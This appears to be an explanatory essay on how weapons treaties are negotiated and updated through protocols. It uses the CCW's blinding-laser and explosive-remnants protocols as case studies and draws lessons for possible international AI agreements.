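# How weapons conventions added protocols for new technologies, and what AI agreements can learn

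## How weapons treaties are made and changed

A weapons convention is a treaty in which states agree to ban, limit or control some kind of weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted the use of chemical and biological weapons. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Project Ploughshares study of earlier disarmament efforts, describes the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Later agreements dealt with landmines, blinding lasers, cluster munitions and the arms trade. These treaties stay in place for decades while weapons change, so governments have had to find ways to update them. Some attempts worked quickly, some took decades and some failed. They are relevant to an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), which would have to cope with a technology that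 changes faster than most weapons do.

### From proposal to binding law

A treaty starts when one or more governments propose a rule for states. Discussing the proposal commits no one. Before states can draft a text, they normally need a mandate, a decision by an international body to open negotiations on a given subject. Governments that dislike the likely result have good reason to fight it at this point. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, needs an agreed mandate for each item on its agenda, as delegates heard at the UN General Assembly's *123rd plenary meeting* (1996). Its members disagree about which item should come first, and the Conference has gone more than 25 years without substantive negotiations, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by two UN disarmament officials (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026).

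Similarly, a conference on conventional weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

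Negotiations last until diplomats have settled the wording and their governments have approved it. The Conference on Disarmament spent about three years negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear test explosions.

Adoption is the formal act that fixes a treaty's text, but it does not bind any state. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty conference by default adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign the treaty. Signing usually shows only that a state is willing to continue the process, though it also obliges the state in good faith not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty. The time between signing and ratification allows governments to win approval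 at home, often from a parliament, and pass any laws the treaty requires.

A treaty enters into force on the date it becomes legally binding on the states that have accepted it. Drafters choose the condition for entry into force, and the UN's *Treaty Handbook* gives examples of low and high thresholds. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed acceptance by six states. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty, plus a waiting period of at least 60 days. The CTBT needs every state listed in one of its annexes, plus 180 days. The NUS Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives its status as "Not In Force", and that is still true thirty years after adoption. Even the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules on how states make treaties, dates from 1969 but took effect only in January 1980.

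### Protocols, annexes and review conferences

An amendment changes a treaty for all its parties, and by default it needs the same formalities as the original. If the treaty has no amendment clause, every party must consent. Few governments want to repeat this process each time a new weapon appears, so drafters have devised simpler procedures.

A framework convention sets general terms and procedures and leaves specific rules to later protocols. Each of these protocols is an agreement with its own obligations, and it binds only the states that separately consent to it. According to the UN Treaty Collection, this design makes treaty-making simpler and faster. Its example is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which states adopted in 1987, two years after the framework convention. The drawback is that parties to the same convention can be bound by different rules.

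An annex is a section at the back of a treaty, usually containing lists, technical limits or procedures. It binds the parties just as the main text does, but drafters can give it an easier amendment rule. One such rule is the objection procedure, under which a change takes effect a set time after it is circulated unless a party objects. The *Treaty Handbook* lists this beside the ordinary method, in which a change takes effect only after a set number of ratifications. A government that does nothing therefore delays a change under the ordinary method but allows it under the objection procedure.

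A review conference is a meeting, usually held every five years, at which the parties examine how a treaty is working and may decide on changes. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) held their eleventh in New York in the spring of 2026. Diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks reviewing compliance and looking for further steps, but did not agree on a document for the third consecutive time, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

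### How one state can stop a decision

Most disarmament bodies decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes only if no participating state formally objects. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity because, as Ebo and Prizeman point out, a state can let a text through while disagreeing with parts of it, and put its reservations on the record. Some states go further and "dissociate" themselves from passages they do not intend to follow. Neither step is a formal objection, which InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, defines as a spoken or written statement by which a delegation tells the meeting that it opposes adoption.

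The test ban is the simplest example. In August 1996 India objected to the CTBT text in the Conference on Disarmament. According to IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996), this prevented the Conference from even referring the treaty to the United Nations, however many other members were in favour. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, where states can vote, and on 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India's objection had delayed adoption by a few weeks. But India is also one of the states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, and it has never signed.

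A treaty conference can fail without any state formally blocking agreement. At the 2026 NPT conference, the president, Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus on his eight-page draft and never put it forward. An important sticking point was a sentence on Iran's nuclear ambitions that the United States insisted on and Iran refused. The NPT parties decide by consensus more by habit than by legal requirement. The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once efforts at consensus have failed and 48 hours have passed, but the parties have never adopted a decision this way because most of them think a divided outcome would carry little political weight.

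Project Ploughshares objects that many forums now treat consensus as unanimity, which gives every country a veto. Ebo and Prizeman report the same frustration, especially from Mexico, and add that governments that quietly agree with an objector can hide behind it. The argument for the rule is that it keeps militarily powerful states in the negotiations, including those that doubt any new law is needed, and that limits on possessing a weapon achieve little without the states that possess it. Both sides seem to be right, which may be why the rule has survived.

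### The main agreements

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework convention. It was adopted in October 1980, entered into force in December 1983 and had 128 parties as of July 2024. Its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two of them to join. The parties decide by consensus, and the convention sets out a procedure for adding protocols.

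The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons outright, and nearly every state belongs to it. It has no inspection body. The parties make decisions mainly at review conferences, where they act by consensus.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and nearly every state has joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies compliance. Its members seek consensus first but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote.

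The export control regimes are informal groups, not treaties. Each consists of a few dozen supplier states that agree by consensus on control lists, which name the goods, software and technology whose export needs a government licence. Members then apply the lists through national law. Supplier countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996, for conventional arms and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications (Nelson, 2022, *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*).

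### When technology outruns the rules

A rule that fits the technology of its day can later miss a new weapon. Nelson, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, gives the example of certain 3D printers, which escape control until someone adds them to a list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not update its list until the early 1990s, after Iran had exploited technology missing from it. In other cases, a rule covers a new weapon only in principle. Several "exotic" Russian weapons appeared to fall under New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear arms, but the two governments had not brought them into the agreement by name. Some rules also keep restricting technology that no longer matters. For example, a licence requirement set at a fixed computing speed covers more and more ordinary machines as chips improve.

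Updating a rule can also go wrong. In 2013 the Wassenaar states moved to control software for penetrating computer networks, hoping to keep it from governments that would spy on their own citizens. The language was so broad that it also covered tools for monitoring systems and supplying security patches. Companies protested, fearing harm to programs that pay outside researchers to find flaws, and the US government had the controls renegotiated.

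Nelson blames the pace of innovation for much of the recent decline of arms control, but some of her evidence suggests other causes. For example, the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran because it thought the terms were too narrow and too weak, which did not depend on any new technology.

States have used five routes to adapt their rules:

1. The parties to a framework convention add a protocol on the new weapon.
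2. Drafters word the original ban broadly, by purpose instead of by item, and later review conferences confirm that it reaches new developments.
3. The parties amend a technical annex, such as a list of chemicals, and leave the main text alone.
4. Supplier states update an informal export control list, with no treaty involved.
5. States that cannot get a decision in one forum leave it and write a new treaty elsewhere.

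### Measuring speed by three dates

These routes can be compared by their dates of first formal proposal, adoption, and entry into force. The time from proposal to adoption is how long states took to agree with one another. The time from adoption to entry into force depends on how quickly governments approve the text at home and how demanding a condition the drafters set for it to take effect.

The starting date needs the most care. One example is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons. North Korea, Iran and Syria blocked consensus on it at the final negotiating conference. Its supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 2 April 2013, and it entered into force in December 2014. Project Ploughshares and Ebo and Prizeman together give four possible starting points.

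| Starting event | Date | Time to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on the need for talks about arms transfers | 1978 | about 35 years |
| Code of conduct proposed by Nobel peace laureates | May 1997 | almost 16 years |
| Seven states' draft resolution, "Towards an arms trade treaty" | July 2006 | 6 years 8 months |
| First negotiating conference | July 2012 | about 9 months |

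The first formal proposal is the first time a government requests a binding rule on the subject from a body with the power to act. For the Arms Trade Treaty, that was in July 2006. Starting earlier would count years of campaigning and general appeals as negotiating time. Starting in 2012 would leave out the struggle for a mandate, which often takes most of the time, so a forum that was slow to begin negotiating would look fast. The choice still takes some judgement, and a case could be made for 1978.

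Informal control lists never legally enter into force. The nearest equivalent of the third date is the day a member government writes the change into its own export rules, and that day can differ between members.

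## Blinding lasers: how a protocol was added before the weapon spread

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is the usual example of updating a weapons treaty by adding a protocol. Governments added it to the CCW when an American and a Chinese company were each close to selling a portable laser, and before any army was known to have blinded enemy troops with one. Rosert (2021) points out in *Majorities, Not Consensus* that it is the only ban on a whole category of weapon that the CCW's parties have agreed on since 1980.

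### How the CCW adds a protocol

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) sets out the procedure in Articles 4, 5 and 8. Under Article 8, any party may at any time propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The proposal goes to the UN Secretary-General, who passes it to the other parties and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, want one, the Secretary-General must call it promptly. All states may participate fully, including those outside the convention. By contrast, only the states bound by an existing protocol can adopt amendments to it, and states outside the convention may only observe.

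Under Article 8, if ten years passed after the convention's entry into force without any such conference, a single party could also request a conference to review the whole convention and consider new protocols. Protocol IV came about this way. The parties have since set the dates of review conferences themselves. In 2001, for example, they agreed to meet again no later than 2006, according to a later United Nations conference paper.

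A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have notified the Secretary-General that they consent to it. For a state that consents later, it takes effect six months after that state's notice. Under Article 4, each state must accept two protocols on joining and may add others at any time. If only some belligerents in a war have accepted a protocol, they remain bound by it toward one another. A state can withdraw from a protocol with one year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

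The word "consensus" does not appear in any of these articles. Under Article 8, a conference "may agree" on a protocol and adopts it "in the same manner as this Convention". Rosert explains that the 1980 conference adopted the convention without a vote because the delegates could not agree on how to vote, although the result looks like a precedent for consensus. Rule 34 of the conference's rules of procedure does not name a voting method and only refers back to Article 8. In 1995 the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised that the lack of a decision in 1980 had created no rule for the future and that the conference was free to choose another procedure.

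Whether decisions would require consensus still seemed an open question at the time. Doswald-Beck (1996), then a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the coming review conference looked likely to decide to require it. Consensus has since become more firmly established. United Nations minutes of the Third Review Conference record, beside Rule 34, that the parties had always negotiated by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote.

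Consensus in the CCW is therefore a matter of practice. Rosert thinks a majority of the parties could replace it with a two-thirds voting rule by treating the change as a procedural decision. States that benefit from the present practice would probably dispute this, and could argue that "in the same manner" requires the parties to do what the 1980 conference did. Voting would not force a protocol on these states, since each state consents separately. It would only end their power to stop others from adopting one.

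### Nine years from proposal to adoption

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland submitted a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend alongside the Red Cross organisations. It would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal because of the suffering they cause. According to Doswald-Beck, a few states with an interest in such weapons opposed it, and most of the others thought battlefield lasers were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care in developing new weapons. Sweden then proposed a ban at the UN General Assembly in November 1986 and again a year later, but other states remained indifferent.

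The ICRC held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991 to collect evidence. The first covered whether anyone was likely to build such weapons on a large scale, and the second covered the technology and its effects on the eye. At the third, experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it is better to be blinded than killed. At the fourth, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the law. They disagreed on whether the existing rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering already covered blinding lasers, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a CCW protocol. Sweden later explained in a working paper that a general principle is not enough when governments need a definite answer about a new weapon. Human Rights Watch quotes the paper in *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum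 to CCW delegates.

Any party could have started the Article 8 procedure at this point, but it would have needed at least eighteen supporters, and few governments cared. The opportunity came from efforts to strengthen the landmine protocol. France asked for a review conference in February 1993, and 29 parties did the same in December and recommended that a Group of Governmental Experts prepare it. Sweden had to press persistently to get a phrase allowing the experts to consider proposals on "future Protocols", and the phrase did not mention lasers.

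The group met four times between February 1994 and January 1995. At its third meeting, in August 1994, it gave one session to new protocols, and Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a text. Sweden's would have banned using laser beams against people when the intended or expected result was serious damage to their eyesight. The ICRC's would have gone further by banning blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Twelve of the thirteen states that spoke favoured banning the use of lasers to blind. By January, 25 states supported a protocol and the chairman had drafted one. Only the United States opposed having any protocol. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the US delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would outweigh "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

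The United States reversed its position within eight months. The ICRC had published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and had recruited doctors' and veterans' associations to its campaign. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten active or dormant American laser programmes. Doswald-Beck credits that report, the press coverage and further ICRC contacts with prompting a high-level Pentagon study. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry. On 1 September Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them.

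The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. Ambassador Hoffmann of Germany, who chaired the laser negotiations, set aside four half-day sessions for them. China had not revealed its position beforehand, but on the second day it said it was ready to negotiate. On 3 October a small group of the most concerned states settled the hardest articles in private, then presented the result as the only wording possible. Fifteen states regretted that the protocol was not stricter. The conference adopted it on 13 October.

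| Event | Date | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal (Sweden, General Assembly) | November 1986 | |
| Adoption | 13 October 1995 | about 8 years 11 months |
| Entry into force | 30 July 1998 | about 2 years 9 months |

The whole process took about 11 years and 8 months from Sweden's 1986 proposal in the General Assembly. That proposal counts as the start because the General Assembly can call for negotiations on a CCW protocol, although it cannot adopt one. Adoption came 14 months after the CCW's own experts first had a written text before them, in August 1994. Sweden and the ICRC spent the more than seven years between the proposal and that text persuading other governments that the subject deserved a negotiation.

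The delay after adoption was procedural. Doswald-Beck had expected some delay because most governments would send the protocol to their parliaments together with the revised landmine protocol, which was not ready until May 1996. Under the six-month rule, the twentieth state must have consented around the end of January 1998.

### What the protocol bans

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. It also forbids parties to transfer them to anyone, including armed groups. Austria had pressed for the transfer ban, arguing that a party might otherwise pass the weapon to a state outside the protocol, which could then use it. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four others opposed this because a production ban would need verification, which there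 was no time to negotiate. The protocol therefore leaves governments free to develop, make and store blinding lasers.

The phrase "specifically designed" came from the Pentagon's new policy, and delegates disagreed about its meaning. The Americans said it covered a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French delegation understood it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any dual-purpose weapon. The British preferred "primarily". The ICRC urged the negotiators to write the American meaning into the text, and they added "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Without those words, a manufacturer could have avoided the ban by advertising a second use.

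Unenhanced vision means sight with the naked eye or with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. The United States wanted the ban limited to unenhanced vision so that it could keep lasers designed to attack optical systems.

Article 2 covers all other military lasers. The chairman's draft had prohibited using any laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers might face war crimes charges when a rangefinder, which measures the distance to a target, accidentally blinded someone. Germany proposed banning orders to blind, but China replied that this would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. The final version requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, against permanent blindness. It is weaker than the draft because it does not directly prohibit using an ordinary laser as a blinding weapon.

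Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Negotiators added the words about optical equipment on the evening of 3 October, apparently to win the last objectors over to Article 2. The words leave unclear whether the exemption covers lasers aimed at binoculars, which blind the person looking through them without damaging the glass. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is deliberate and direct, so the exemption cannot apply. That reading is sensible, but the protocol does not state it explicitly.

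Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a loss of sight that cannot be reversed or corrected, seriously disables the person and will never improve. The disability counts as serious if the person's visual acuity, measured using both eyes, is below 20/200 on the Snellen scale. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200 feet. The United States had proposed a stricter test of 20/400 and wanted a precise figure so that states could judge compliance.

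Professor Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, considered any visual acuity figure irrelevant. Acuity measures blur, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Delegates kept the number because no other international measure existed, and added a description in words to make up for its faults. Read literally, the number would exclude a soldier who lost sight in one eye, and it does not account for lost side vision. The conference's final declaration listed field of vision among the questions that parties might reopen.

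| Act | Status under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser designed to blind people permanently | Banned |
| Supplying one to another state or an armed group | Banned |
| Developing, producing or stockpiling one | Not banned |
| Using a dazzler, designed to blind only temporarily | Not banned, but precautions apply |
| Measuring distance or marking targets, with accidental eye injuries | Allowed, with precautions |
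| Attacking cameras and electronic sensors | Allowed, with precautions |
| Using a laser designed to kill people or destroy equipment | Not banned, but precautions apply |

A commentator in Just Security questions why the law should forbid lasers designed to blind but permit those designed to kill. The ICRC defended the distinction by arguing that blindness, unlike other injuries, causes very severe disability and near-total dependence on others. The commentator considers this argument outdated and insensitive toward disabled people.

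The protocol does not provide for inspections. Austria, with strong support from India, proposed a clause requiring parties to consult one another about compliance, but the negotiators ran out of time for it.

### What happened to the weapons

In the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber", known as the ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy combatants, especially those aiming through an optical instrument, as a major application. Doswald-Beck writes that by the following year there were "indications" that Norinco had taken it off the market, but she does not describe them, so the evidence on the Chinese side is thin.

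The American case is better documented. Lockheed-Sanders had developed the Laser Countermeasure System to be mounted on an M16 rifle. It was officially meant to detect and jam enemy optics, but it could also permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, and the Army had not ruled out using it for that. Full production was due in 1995. On 5 October, the day the Vienna negotiators finished their text, the Pentagon told the Army to stop the programme. It announced the cancellation a week later. Officials said that the system did not fit the new policy and that they hoped to stop a dangerous weapon from spreading.

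Norinco had a blinding laser for sale, and in the early 1980s British warships carried a "Laser Dazzle Sight", which Doswald-Beck calls the only blinding laser ever deployed. Human Rights Watch's 2015 statement that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict" is therefore too strong about production.

### Whether the protocol caused the restraint

Protocol IV cannot have stopped the American programme by legal obligation. The Pentagon changed its policy six weeks before the protocol was adopted and cancelled its rifle-mounted laser eight days before. The protocol did not bind any country until 1998, and the United States did not consent to it until 2009.

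The campaign for the protocol probably changed American policy. In January 1995 the United States opposed any new rule, and its Army was preparing to buy the weapon. The record contains no evidence that the laser had failed a test or become too expensive, although Congress had delayed its decision on production. The policy review came after the programmes were publicly exposed and legislators applied pressure, and the Pentagon had to take a position in time for the approaching conference.

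Crootof (2015), however, argues in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the ban succeeded largely because states gave up little. Lasers that dazzle temporarily, like those American forces used in Iraq, can often achieve the same military aim. Armies also kept their laser rangefinders and target markers, which mattered far more to them. Perry's announcement supports her argument, since most of it is about how vital lasers are to American forces.

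Governments with advanced armies had another selfish reason to agree. The ICRC's experts predicted that blinding lasers would spread quickly, and the ICRC told the Vienna conference that each would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. According to a report on the 1991 expert meeting, developed countries would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

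These explanations are compatible. The weapon's low military value made it easy to give up, but the US Army was still about to buy it, and someone had to make the Pentagon consider whether to give it up. The protocol's effect after 1995 is harder to judge. It gave other governments a common rule and made a later reversal more embarrassing, but there is no similar unregulated weapon to compare it with.

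### Compliance and laser weapons by 2026

Crootof reported in 2015 that no party had violated the protocol and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. No confirmed case has become public since. Without inspections, a hidden stockpile could easily go unnoticed, though it would not violate the protocol. A 2024 copy of the United Nations' status entry for the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties, the same number Rosert counted in January 2021. The CCW has 128 parties, so about 19 of them have never accepted the laser ban.

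Lasers of other kinds have spread. In July 2025 the German government summoned China's ambassador and accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea, which China denied. In November 2025 the British defence secretary, John Healey, accused the Russian ship *Yantar* of directing lasers at air force pilots. Neither government reported permanent eye injuries. Israel's military received its first Iron Beam, a high-energy laser for shooting down rockets and drones, in December 2025.

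The protocol is weakest in dealing with incidents like the two involving aircraft. Doswald-Beck noted that any laser able to blind temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. So a dazzler's legality depends on what its makers designed it to do, which an outsider can rarely determine from a single flash.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch presented Protocol IV in 2015 as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons raised similar concerns, including rapid spread to repressive governments and armed groups, and doubt about whether existing law was sufficient. It also cited the protocol in response to fears that a ban would hold back useful technology. Several governments had voiced the same fear about the laser ban in Vienna, but laser guidance and laser eye surgery have both flourished since.

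Crootof replied that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have little in common. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, its effects are well understood, the prohibition is clear and narrow, violations can be identified, and the public is concerned. She found that blinding lasers met many of the conditions, but that for autonomous weapons only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and work where people would die, armies were already using some, and states could not agree on which systems the term covers.

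Crootof's list has weaknesses as a test. Blinding lasers did not meet every condition either, because they were new and nobody can inspect for them. Crootof also doesn't say how much each condition matters, so counting how many a weapon meets doesn't settle much. But the conditions about military value and available substitutes explain much of what happened in 1995, and autonomous weapons look very different on both. Permanent blindness also leaves medical evidence, whereas an attack chosen by software may look the same as one chosen by a person.

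Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection. It conceded that autonomous weapons might transform warfare in a way blinding lasers would not have, but concluded that this greater danger made an early ban more urgent. Crootof answered that this argument does not address whether states will give up a weapon they expect to rely on. Both points can be true, since states may resist banning a useful weapon even when its danger is a good reason to ban it.

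Human Rights Watch hoped that the CCW would agree on a negotiating mandate in December 2016 and finish a protocol on autonomous weapons within one or two years. The CCW still had no mandate in November 2026. That fits Crootof's forecast, but a major power that keeps opposing a protocol may still change its position. American opposition to a laser protocol also looked firm in January 1995, but the Pentagon was able to drop it by September because the proposed rule left nearly all of its lasers unrestricted. For autonomous weapons, Crootof preferred a new framework convention with protocols on accountability, proliferation and other specific subjects, arguing that states may regulate what they will not prohibit.

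## Explosive remnants of war: a protocol on clearing up instead of a ban

Five years after the laser ban, the ICRC asked the CCW's parties for a protocol on the shells, bombs and grenades that remain on the ground after a war. The parties adopted Protocol V in November 2003. It mostly sets out who has to clear up these remnants, and it doesn't ban any weapon. The parties agreed on it in about three years, a third of the time the laser protocol took.

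### What the mine rules missed

Article 2 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* covers two kinds of munition. Unexploded ordnance is any explosive munition that was fired, dropped or launched but failed to go off. Abandoned ordnance is unused ammunition that one side left behind and no longer controls. Both can last for decades. VOA reported in December 2001 that Polish forces had cleared about 88 million unexploded devices between 1945 and 1981, and that leftover explosives had killed or injured some 11,000 people in Laos since 1973.

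Landmines already had their own rules by then. The CCW's amended Protocol II of 1996 requires armies to record where they lay mines and to clear them afterwards, and a separate treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. But these rules did not cover dud shells, which are dangerous because they malfunctioned, not by design. Maresca (2004) explains in *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war* that each state was traditionally responsible only for its own territory. A poor country therefore had to remove other armies' bombs itself, even if it had taken no part in the war.

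An ICRC study in Kosovo found that munitions other than anti-personnel mines caused more than two thirds of the civilian casualties from unexploded ordnance. Submunitions, the small bombs that a cluster bomb scatters over a wide area, were a particular problem.

### From proposal to protocol

The UN Environment Programme drew attention to explosive remnants in 1983. The General Assembly then adopted several resolutions, but no rules followed. In early 2000 the ICRC and Landmine Action, a British campaign group, met to discuss cluster bombs and decided to press for rules on all leftover munitions except anti-personnel mines. The CCW's next review conference was due in December 2001. Most of the government experts the ICRC consulted in September 2000 liked the idea, though several expected long and complex talks and wanted to leave the subject to a later conference.

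The ICRC submitted its proposal to the conference's preparatory committee that December. It would require users of munitions to clear what remained or help others do so, give technical information to clearance organisations, and warn civilians. Similar duties already existed for mines. The ICRC also wanted to ban the use of submunitions against military targets in populated areas, and Switzerland proposed that all new submunitions have a device to destroy them if the main fuse failed. The Netherlands and 26 co-sponsors, including the United States, Britain and Israel, submitted a paper to organise the discussion.

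The 2001 review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which met for five weeks in 2002. Support grew for general duties to clear remnants, share information and give warnings. Restrictions on the weapons themselves had much less support. China, Russia and Pakistan objected to the cost of self-destruct devices and of altering or destroying existing stocks, while Russia and the United States said that existing law on targeting was adequate. The group therefore proposed to negotiate only on "post-conflict remedial measures of a generic nature", and the parties approved this in December 2002. "Generic" meant that the rules would apply to all munitions, with no special treatment for submunitions.

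Chris Sanders, a Dutch ambassador, chaired three negotiating sessions in March, June and November 2003. The United States preferred a political declaration, which it thought would be quicker to finish, but nearly every other party wanted binding law. The United States agreed to a protocol only at the last session, after changes to several key provisions.

| Event | Date | Time since previous event |
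|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | December 2000 | |
| Mandate to study the subject | December 2001 | about 1 year |
| Mandate to negotiate | December 2002 | about 1 year |
| Adoption | 28 November 2003 | about 11 months |
| Entry into force | 12 November 2006 | about 2 years 11 months |

The starting date is December 2000 whether the count begins with the ICRC's proposal or a government's, because Switzerland requested binding rules at the same meeting. Adoption came about 2 years and 11 months after the proposal, and the whole process took about 5 years and 11 months. Starting from the 1983 report would add 17 years in which no government asked the CCW for anything.

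Governments took as long to bring the protocol into force as to agree on it. According to the dates in the United Nations' *Final document* (2025) of a later conference, 18 states had consented by the end of March 2006. Albania, Liechtenstein and Switzerland consented on 12 May, which took the total past the required 20 and started the CCW's six-month waiting period before entry into force.

### What the parties have to do

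Nearly every duty in the protocol comes with words that limit it.

| Duty | Who owes it | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and clear remnants (Article 3) | Whoever controls the territory | "as soon as feasible" |
| Help to clear remnants elsewhere (Article 3) | Whoever used the munitions | "where feasible" |
| Record munitions used or abandoned (Article 4) | All parties to the conflict | "as far as practicable" |
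| Hand over those records (Article 4) | Whoever used or abandoned the munitions | "as far as practicable", subject to "legitimate security interests" |
| Protect civilians (Article 5) | Whoever controls the territory | "all feasible precautions" |
| Help with older remnants (Article 7) | States "in a position to do so" | "as necessary and feasible" |
| Help with clearance, risk education and victims' care (Article 8) | States "in a position to do so" | |
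| Make munitions more reliable (Article 9) | All parties to the protocol | Voluntary |

Clearance begins when active fighting ends, without waiting for a peace treaty. The side that controls the territory must survey, mark and remove the remnants, starting with the areas that pose a serious humanitarian risk. A former enemy that used munitions there must help with money, equipment, expertise or staff, directly or through a third party such as the UN. Earlier drafts required the side that used the munitions only "to cooperate". The ICRC objected that each side would accuse the other of not cooperating and nothing would happen. An American proposal late in the talks produced the stronger wording.

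Under a technical annex, a government should record the areas it targeted, the type and approximate number of munitions, and where duds probably lie. It should later release these details with instructions for recognising each munition and disposing of it safely. The annex is voluntary, but Maresca argues that a state can hardly carry out Article 4, which is binding, without recording what the annex lists.

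To protect civilians, Article 5 lists warnings, fences, monitoring and risk education, which teaches people how to live near explosives they cannot yet remove. The annex also recommends quality control in factories, live-fire tests, careful storage and training, so that fewer munitions fail. France objected to putting voluntary advice into a binding treaty, so the negotiators added a preamble, the only one in any CCW protocol, to make clear that the mix of binding rules and voluntary advice is intentional.

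The protocol contains no inspections and no penalties. Parties must train their forces in the rules and consult one another about problems.

### How the qualifiers and the cut-off date weakened it

Maresca defends the limiting words because nobody can clear land under fire or work with an enemy that refuses all contact. He adds that governments could undermine the protocol by abusing these words. That risk is considerable, because no one has the authority to decide whether help was feasible. The protocol sets no minimum amount of help and no deadline, so a government that offers nothing can always say it was unable to help.

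Whether the protocol should cover remnants from earlier wars was one of the last questions to be settled. Austria, Brazil, China and Pakistan wanted it to. Italy, France and Japan opposed this, and other states worried about retroactive obligations. Under the compromise in Article 7, affected states may "seek and receive" help with old remnants, and states able to help must do so, but no state has a particular duty to clean up after its own past wars.

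The cut-off is the date the protocol takes effect for the country where the explosives lie. Laos consented in 2012 and Iraq in 2014, so American bombs dropped on Laos during the Vietnam War and on Iraq during the 2003 invasion count as old remnants. The protocol also applies only on the territory of its parties, so a party that bombs a non-party owes it no help with clearance under these rules. A country therefore gains most by joining before it is attacked, although joining may seem least urgent then.

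### Why the major military powers accepted it

All five permanent members of the UN Security Council supported the text. It did not require them to give up, redesign or destroy any weapon, and the negotiators had dropped the two proposals on submunitions that would have required changes in design or use. Most of the burden would come after a future war, when a government could still argue about what was feasible. The five had already accepted comparable duties for mines.

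No government explicitly gave these reasons, but they closely match how the negotiations went. Russia and China resisted the costly proposals and accepted the rest, and the United States dropped its objection to a binding text after the main clauses changed.

Not every state that supported the text went on to join. France consented to be bound in 2006, Russia in 2008, the United States in 2009 and China in 2010, but Britain waited until May 2024. Israel, which co-sponsored the Dutch paper in 2000, and Japan, which was active in the talks, were still observers in 2025.

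### The record since 2006

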